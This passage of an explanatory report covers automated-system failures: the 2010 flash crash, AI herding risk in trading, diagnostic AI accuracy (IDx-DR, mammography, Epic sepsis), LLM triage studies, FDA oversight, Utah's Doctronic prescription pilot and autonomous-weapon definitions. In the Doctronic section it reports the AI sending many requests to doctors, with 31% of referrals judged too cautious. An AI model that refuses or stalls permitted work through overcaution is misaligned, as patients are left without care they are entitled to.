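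Traders in that third fund could still see the price of S&P 500 futures, so they did not lack information about the index. The halts may have deterred them, since a trader who buys a fund just before a halt cannot sell it until trading resumes. But halts also happen in funds that are already trading badly, so the comparison doesn't prove that the halts caused the damage.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because the official index still used Friday's closing prices for New York stocks that hadn't opened yet. The index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since that fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. In April 2016 the SEC (2016) changed the reference price for stocks that do not trade in the opening auction, to prevent unnecessary pauses.

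### Surveillance for manipulation

Some harmful orders pass every limit because each one looks normal by itself. Suppose a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares priced at $20. She places large orders to buy the same stock just below that price. Other traders take these orders as a sign of demand and bid $20.05. She sells her shares for an extra $500 and cancels her buy orders. This is called spoofing, and detecting it requires looking at the whole sequence of orders.

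Surveillance software searches for such sequences after they occur. The FCA also combines data from many firms to look for manipulation and insider dealing, so it can detect schemes spread across several brokers.

The Citigroup business whose order limits and live monitoring failed in May 2022 had also failed at surveillance. In August 2022 the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) fined it £12.6 million for breaking rules that included the market abuse requirement to detect and report suspicious trades. The regulator's head of enforcement said the firm had not fully implemented new requirements on time. Missing surveillance produces no signal like the huge loss that exposed Knight's missing control within minutes, so a firm may see only a reassuring lack of alerts.

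### How much of a flash crash can be undone

On 6 May 2010, before the current price bands existed, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the investigation by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a fund company started a program to sell $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

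That rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast-trading firms then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800, even though no new long-term buyers had appeared. Something like this happened at 2:45, when these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

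The futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices stabilised and began to recover. Many individual stocks kept falling because the firms that usually buy them had withdrawn. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to sensible levels.

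After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. Suppose two investors each owned a share worth $40 at 2:40, and automatic orders sold one for $15 and the other for $20. The $15 sale was cancelled because it was 62.5% below the earlier price. The $20 sale was 50% below, so it stood, and that investor lost half the share's value even though the stock soon returned to $40.

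Financial harm can therefore be reversed, unlike a death in a blackout, but a recovery in prices is not enough. Someone has to cancel the trade or compensate the loser. But during the crash, some firms held back from buying partly because they feared that later cancellations would leave them with unwanted positions. Regulators responded by writing clearer rules on which trades to cancel.

### Many firms relying on the same models

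The flash crash is also the best evidence here of automated systems acting alike. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move. Each pause was prudent by itself, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Similar thresholds and the same falling prices were enough to cause this, without a shared AI model.

Regulators worry that AI could make such herding more common. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported that efforts to monitor AI use in finance were still at an early stage. The committee's warning is a plausible forecast, but none of the incidents above involved firms using the same machine-learning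 model.

Firms that use the same model and data are more likely to stop buying at the same time. Suppose ten firms normally stand ready to buy, and each withdraws in 10% of stressful moments. If they decide independently, all ten withdraw together once in 10 billion such moments. If they all follow the same model with the same data, this happens once in ten. A regulator who examined any single firm would see the same 10% in both cases. Real firms fall between these extremes, since even those with the same model have different holdings, customers and risk limits.

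Existing duties apply to AI trading, but mainly one firm at a time. A broker's order limits have to work whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model chose the trade. But if 40 firms using similar models each sell $100 million of the same shares, every order may be within its firm's limits even though the sales total $4 billion. SR 26-2, the US guidance on banks' models, does not address these combined sales because it also applies to one bank at a time.

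Exchange halts respond to the combined effect of firms' trading, whatever caused it. They give people time to look for an error and find new buyers. But if firms restart the same models with the same data after five minutes, the selling may resume. Regulators could test for this before a crisis by giving several firms' models the same simulated price fall and counting how many sell or withdraw.

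## Diagnostic software and its errors

Diagnostic software uses images, test results or a conversation to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Most of it leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, itself diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was the first unsupervised diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in any field of medicine.

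### From a photograph to a referral

A clinic staff member photographs each retina twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Software checks the four images for focus, exposure, colour balance and coverage. If they aren't good enough, the staff member tries again. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try up to three more times.

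Separate detectors then search the images for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another model combines their results into a single score. If the score passes a threshold the developer set in advance, the software reports "more than mild" disease and the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient should return in a year.

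Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system in 2017 at ten American primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had usable results from both methods. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who were ill and cleared 556 of the 621 who were not.

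After statistical adjustment, the software had a sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of other patients cleared) of 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the trial's 85% target. Another 40 patients had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and held the results until the trial ended.

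Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Not ill | 84 | 816 | 900 |
| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |

About half of the referrals are correct. In the trial 73% were, because about a quarter of the participants were ill.

A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but no one examines the 13 in every 100 ill patients whom it clears. Next year's test may detect their disease, and if the errors were random, the software would miss only about 2 of the 100 twice. But it may overlook the same signs in the same eye again. It is less likely to miss the most dangerous cases, since it flagged every trial participant with advanced retinopathy.

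The alternative to the software is often worse. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye examinations as often as recommended, and in earlier studies eye specialists using a standard examination detected between 33% and 73% of cases. But a negative result from the software applies only to diabetic eye disease. The software flagged only five of the 11 participants with a possible sign of glaucoma.

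### Mammograms with one reader or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI gave every scan a risk score. Low-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The marks were advisory, but the sorting removed the second reader from low-risk scans without anyone's approval.

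Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The raw numbers below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

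| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The evidence of benefit is strong because the trial randomly assigned women to the two groups and followed them for two years.

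The fall in interval cancers is less certain. News reports gave it as 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might otherwise have appeared years later, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to tell these apart.

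The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that kills many hospital patients. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

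In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of a widely used sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. It raised alerts for 18% of patients, but only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

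Epic had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%.

The gap came largely from how Epic had defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so an alert could come after a doctor had already decided to treat the patient, too late to be useful. The Michigan researchers excluded these late alerts. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study whose researchers also suspected that the model's predictions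 reflected clinicians' own suspicions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction software in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, is trained on each hospital's own records and uses an international definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

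| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

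### Why a tested model goes wrong

A model can fail on patients unlike those in its training data. The first Epic model used the same fixed weights everywhere, yet its AUROC ranged from 65% to 84% across the four health systems. Wong and colleagues explain that sepsis is harder to predict in patients with complex illnesses and when it begins in hospital. Training on local data narrowed the differences but did not remove them. To catch 60% of cases with version 2, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

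Diagnostic software can also fail when the equipment changes. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff couldn't obtain an image for 40% of the 47 patients examined with a Zeiss camera, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Those 47 may have had eyes that were harder to photograph, so the camera may not explain the whole difference. Staff can see when an image is missing, but if a new camera changed the colours slightly and the images still passed the quality check, any errors this caused would look like normal results.

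Only 63% of the German patients got a result, compared with 96% in the American trial. The German staff didn't use eye drops or retake images that the software had rejected. Patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than those with one, so a clinic that skipped these steps would most often leave its older patients without a result.

Faulty labels are harder to detect. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors recognise 80 cases in one group but only 60 in the other. A model trained on those diagnoses may learn that the same symptoms are less dangerous in the second group. Testing it against the same records wouldn't reveal the error, because the missed cases aren't recorded as sepsis there either.

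In the 2021 Epic test, such labels accounted for much of a gap of at least 13 points in AUROC, although the test did not compare groups of patients. For version 2, Wong and colleagues found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently affected accuracy. But their definition of sepsis counted only patients whose doctors had ordered both laboratory cultures and antibiotics, so if doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the comparison would leave out those patients.

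Performance can decline even if nobody changes the software. In the German study, 47% of one medical student's images were unusable on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, 19% were unusable. The student examined only 86 patients, so these percentages are rough. The decline was easy to notice because the software rejects poor images. If the software became less accurate on the images it accepts, a clinic might not notice for years, since nobody checks the patients it clears.

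A sepsis model may appear to improve while its accuracy declines. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders then count as evidence that the patient had sepsis. Hospitals can look for changes by counting alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports counts from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A sudden rise gives staff a reason to investigate, though it does not show whether the patients or the model's accuracy changed.

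### The same error in hundreds of hospitals

Doctors at different hospitals make different mistakes, so a second doctor may catch what the first one missed. If two hospitals used the same fixed model, it would give a patient whose readings hadn't changed the same score at both, so moving the patient would provide no second opinion from the software.

A shared fault can also be too small for any single hospital to notice. Suppose 200 hospitals each treat 100 sepsis patients a year, and the diagnostic model they share normally misses 40 of the patients at each hospital. A faulty update raises that to 45. Chance alone often changes a hospital's yearly count by five, so no hospital has reason for alarm. Across all 200, however, the model misses an extra 1,000 patients a year. Someone would have to combine the hospitals' records to find the fault.

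*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies of the first Epic model covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 65%. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used the model for years.

A shared model also lets the developer fix a fault once for everyone, if hospitals install the new version. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations, some of which may run several hospitals, still used version 1. Local training makes identical errors less likely, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

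### Language models on written cases

A language model can discuss almost any symptom in a patient's own words, which makes it useful but hard to test. A review cited in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

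Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) compared how well language models diagnose from written cases, which list the symptoms tidily, with how well people do when they consult the models. Three models were given ten cases and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Then 1,298 British adults imagined having the symptoms and consulted either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Those with a language model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the others, and were no better at deciding how urgently to seek care.

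In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their answer. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one model response correctly advised emergency care and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

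The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Current models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not prove it, because neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do in the study.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The cases were designed as a stress test, so 52% is not an estimate of how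 often real users get bad advice in an emergency.

### Language models with real patients

Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 patients at a Boston clinic in 2025, up to five days before their appointments. A doctor watched every text conversation live and could stop it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the supervising doctors had to, although they clarified or corrected something three times. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors who compared treatment plans without knowing their origin rated AMIE's about as safe as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

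The system was supervised and used with fairly low-risk patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Even if 3% of such conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The accuracy figure may also be too high, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinicians who made it had often seen AMIE's list.

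Studies in Kenya come closer to measuring whether patients benefit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an advisory tool called AI Consult that reads clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Early versions raised so many alerts about incomplete medical histories that the developers had to raise the threshold for red.

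*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

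A randomised trial followed between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The tool again improved notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, and reviewers linked no serious harm to it. But epocrates reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant.

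So few patients did badly in either group that better decisions may not have changed these results. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference was at least 0.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. A trial would need about 35,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%.

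## How diagnostic software is approved and monitored

Companies can sell most diagnostic software in the United States without a trial showing that patients do better. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only software that counts as a medical device, and it clears most of these devices because they resemble an earlier product.

### What counts as a medical device

US law generally treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds, including administrative programs, wellness apps and electronic patient records, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. It also exempted software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support, if it meets four criteria:

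- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA treats LumineticsCore as a medical device because it analyses photographs of the retina. A tool like AI Consult, which reads clinicians' notes in Kenya, could be sold in the United States without FDA review if it explained its warnings.

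### Three routes to market

Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and test performance. If a low-risk or moderate-risk product has no such predecessor, the company files a de novo request, which has to show that the product itself is safe and effective. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

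Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the 510(k) route can pass gaps in evidence from one product to the next. If nobody tested the first product on patients, its successors may reach the market without such a test. Small differences can also add up. If each product were allowed a sensitivity two percentage points lower than its predecessor's, the fifth successor could be ten points worse than the original.

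The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

The share of devices with clinical testing depends on what counts as a test, because a clinical performance study may measure only accuracy. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), while 218 had no study and information was missing for the other 180.

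Abulibdeh and colleagues used a stricter test and could link only 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Only three were linked to a trial of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. They found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some trials that began after clearance. But even if the true number were several times higher, most devices would have no registered trial.

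### Which tools left FDA review in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation of the criteria for clinical decision support software. It had previously treated a tool as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now chooses not to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". Developers will therefore often have to judge for themselves whether they need a review.

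The effect on urgent care is less clear. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed "time-critical decision making" from the features that make a tool fail the third criterion. Ranji, in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, still reads the guidance as treating tools for time-sensitive situations as devices, but notes that the FDA's examples of exempt tools include some that recommend antibiotics for an infection, which can be urgent.

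All these exemptions require that the doctor be able to check the software's reasoning, but not that the doctor have time to do so. Cigna's doctors were also able to open patients' files, but that did not ensure that they did.

### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text, images or other content. Evaluators have usually tested medical software on a representative sample of inputs, but a chatbot accepts too many possible inputs for that to be practical. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on alternatives.

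The paper proposes judging risk on two axes, independence and clinical significance. Independence rises from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. Clinical significance is how much harm a wrong output could do. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| | Limited consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
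| Gives information | Explains a normal cholesterol result | Estimates a patient's risk of sepsis |
| Acts alone | Books a routine check-up | Renews a blood thinner |

A developer would first test the finished product with something like a medical board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different groups of patients. A clinical test would follow, which could be anything from a study of past cases to a trial run in a working clinic. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the pass mark might be the performance of a median clinician. The clinical test matters more than the exam, because exam scores did not predict how well volunteers did with a chatbot's help in Bean and colleagues' study.

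The FDA also asked whether to accept more uncertainty before software is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that such monitoring may require new legal powers.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change any rule, and it describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency took comments on it until 19 October 2026.

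### UpDoc: a chatbot around a fixed formula

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026, describing the app as the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a language model.

A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. Patients report their blood sugar readings by voice or text, and software calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. The same inputs always give the same dose. If the app recorded a spoken reading of 115 as 150, the software would calculate the dose for 150, though the doctor's maximum would limit the harm.

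UpDoc took the 510(k) route, and the FDA compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin product. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists only "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The company submitted software tests and a study showing that patients and doctors could use the app safely. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that UpDoc's founders had earlier led a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant, but the FDA's summary gives no results on whether UpDoc itself improves patients' blood sugar.

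Sources disagree about whether UpDoc's clearance was the first for a language model. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The claim of a first clearance and the spokesperson's statement could both be true if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator that lets users enter data through conversation.

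### Doctronic: an AI that renews prescriptions

Utah's pilot with Doctronic gives software more responsibility, because the AI assesses whether a patient should stay on a drug. In August 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

The AI confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It cannot start or change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out these limits.

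The database shows which drugs a patient has collected but not laboratory results or new diagnoses. A patient who has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it may therefore look healthy to both the AI and a doctor who reviews only what the AI gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or book a free video appointment, while letting them refuse both. It argued that the list of eligible drugs already excludes those for which records matter most. Yet it also calls for laboratory results on file for patients taking certain blood thinners or a diuretic, which suggests that the list still included some drugs that require records.

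In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after the state signed the agreement. The state refused because doctors were reviewing every renewal. It later removed one drug from the list. Its AI office also proposed that Doctronic ask patients about bleeding before renewing blood thinners and send anyone who answers yes to a doctor.

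In the early results, the 91% agreement rate for recommended renewals counts only the first doctor's opinion. When that doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and the rate rises to 97% if support from either doctor counts as agreement. This method can only raise the rate, because the first doctor's approval counts as agreement even if a second doctor would have found a mistake. The AI also sent 28% of all requests to a doctor without recommending renewal, and doctors judged 31% of these referrals too cautious.

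The state set clearer thresholds for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The AI passes only if doctors agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both miss the first threshold.

After about three months, the state's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents at Doctronic. That is weak evidence about the AI alone, since doctors could stop its mistakes. The number of renewals was also small. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the system's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.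 The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The next phase may have weaker checks than the state has described. The contract requires doctors to review every renewal after it is issued, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases.

The FDA has not intervened. It regulates devices, while states license doctors, and Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice. Utah has expanded its experiment to pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

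### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must report harmful incidents involving their devices to the FDA, while doctors and nurses may do so voluntarily. This works best for failures that people notice, and they may not notice when software wrongly finds no sign of disease.

Incident reports miss many of the problems that lead to recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching incident report in the FDA's database and no European safety notice.

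Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Some of this gap comes from other differences between the products. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link. Among 950 devices, those without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of these came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Neither study proves that testing prevents recalls, since companies that test their products may also build them more carefully.

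A company that makes a significant change to its software after sale normally needs new FDA clearance, but since 2022 it has been able to agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes. UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, from adding Spanish to updating the highest dose that a doctor can set. Every change must pass all the automated tests and leave the way the software calculates doses unchanged. Such plans suit changes that a company can foresee, so they are harder to write for a chatbot built on another company's language model, which that company may alter at any time.

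In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before sale, and the EU's AI Act adds separate duties. When manufacturers correct a problem, they must issue a safety notice, which national regulators publish. Ren and colleagues found 25 AI devices with problems that appeared in European notices but not in the FDA's database, including seven devices that companies had recalled. American hospitals could therefore learn of some faults sooner by reading the European notices.

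### Who is liable

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a blood thinner for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, and the patient bleeds badly. As long as doctors approve every renewal, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice. Once the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself, it is unclear whom a court would hold responsible. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled the question, mostly because few people have brought it to them.

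Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 Utah's AI office called on the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The state later told the medical board that changes to the pilot included new terms to clarify liability. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but an insurer generally pays only when someone can show that the company is at fault.

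### Does lighter review save lives?

The argument for moving quickly is that patients also die for lack of care. Utah's AI office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking prescribed medicine. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also argues that critics hold AI to a higher standard than existing services. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist who cannot reach the doctor may already give an emergency refill using only pharmacy records.

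The figure of 125,000 deaths is a poor guide to how many Doctronic can prevent. Its co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, which would be 37,500 deaths, but he includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals don't make drugs cheaper. The state's AI office acknowledged in the spring that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. It also concedes that the comparison with pharmacists is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews.

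Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, welcome easier access but warn that AI is much worse at recognising when it needs help than at solving difficult cases. A system that refers only its doubtful cases to a doctor depends on recognising when it needs help. Doctronic's many cautious referrals are reassuring on this point, but the company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. This would save doctors' time but could also lead the system to approve renewals for some patients whom a doctor should have seen.

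As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies evidence from real use. Patients would get new software early, and a company that never tested it would have to stop selling it. The FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had come to rely on.

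## Weapons and warning systems that react to sensors

Some weapons work much like protection relays. A sensor takes a reading, software compares it with a stored pattern, and the weapon fires if the two match, sometimes too quickly for anyone to approve the shot. Armies and navies have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US definitions depend on who chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile aimed at one particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous,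 even if nobody can call it back.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the Pentagon's definitions do not settle, in which a brigade sends drones after a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

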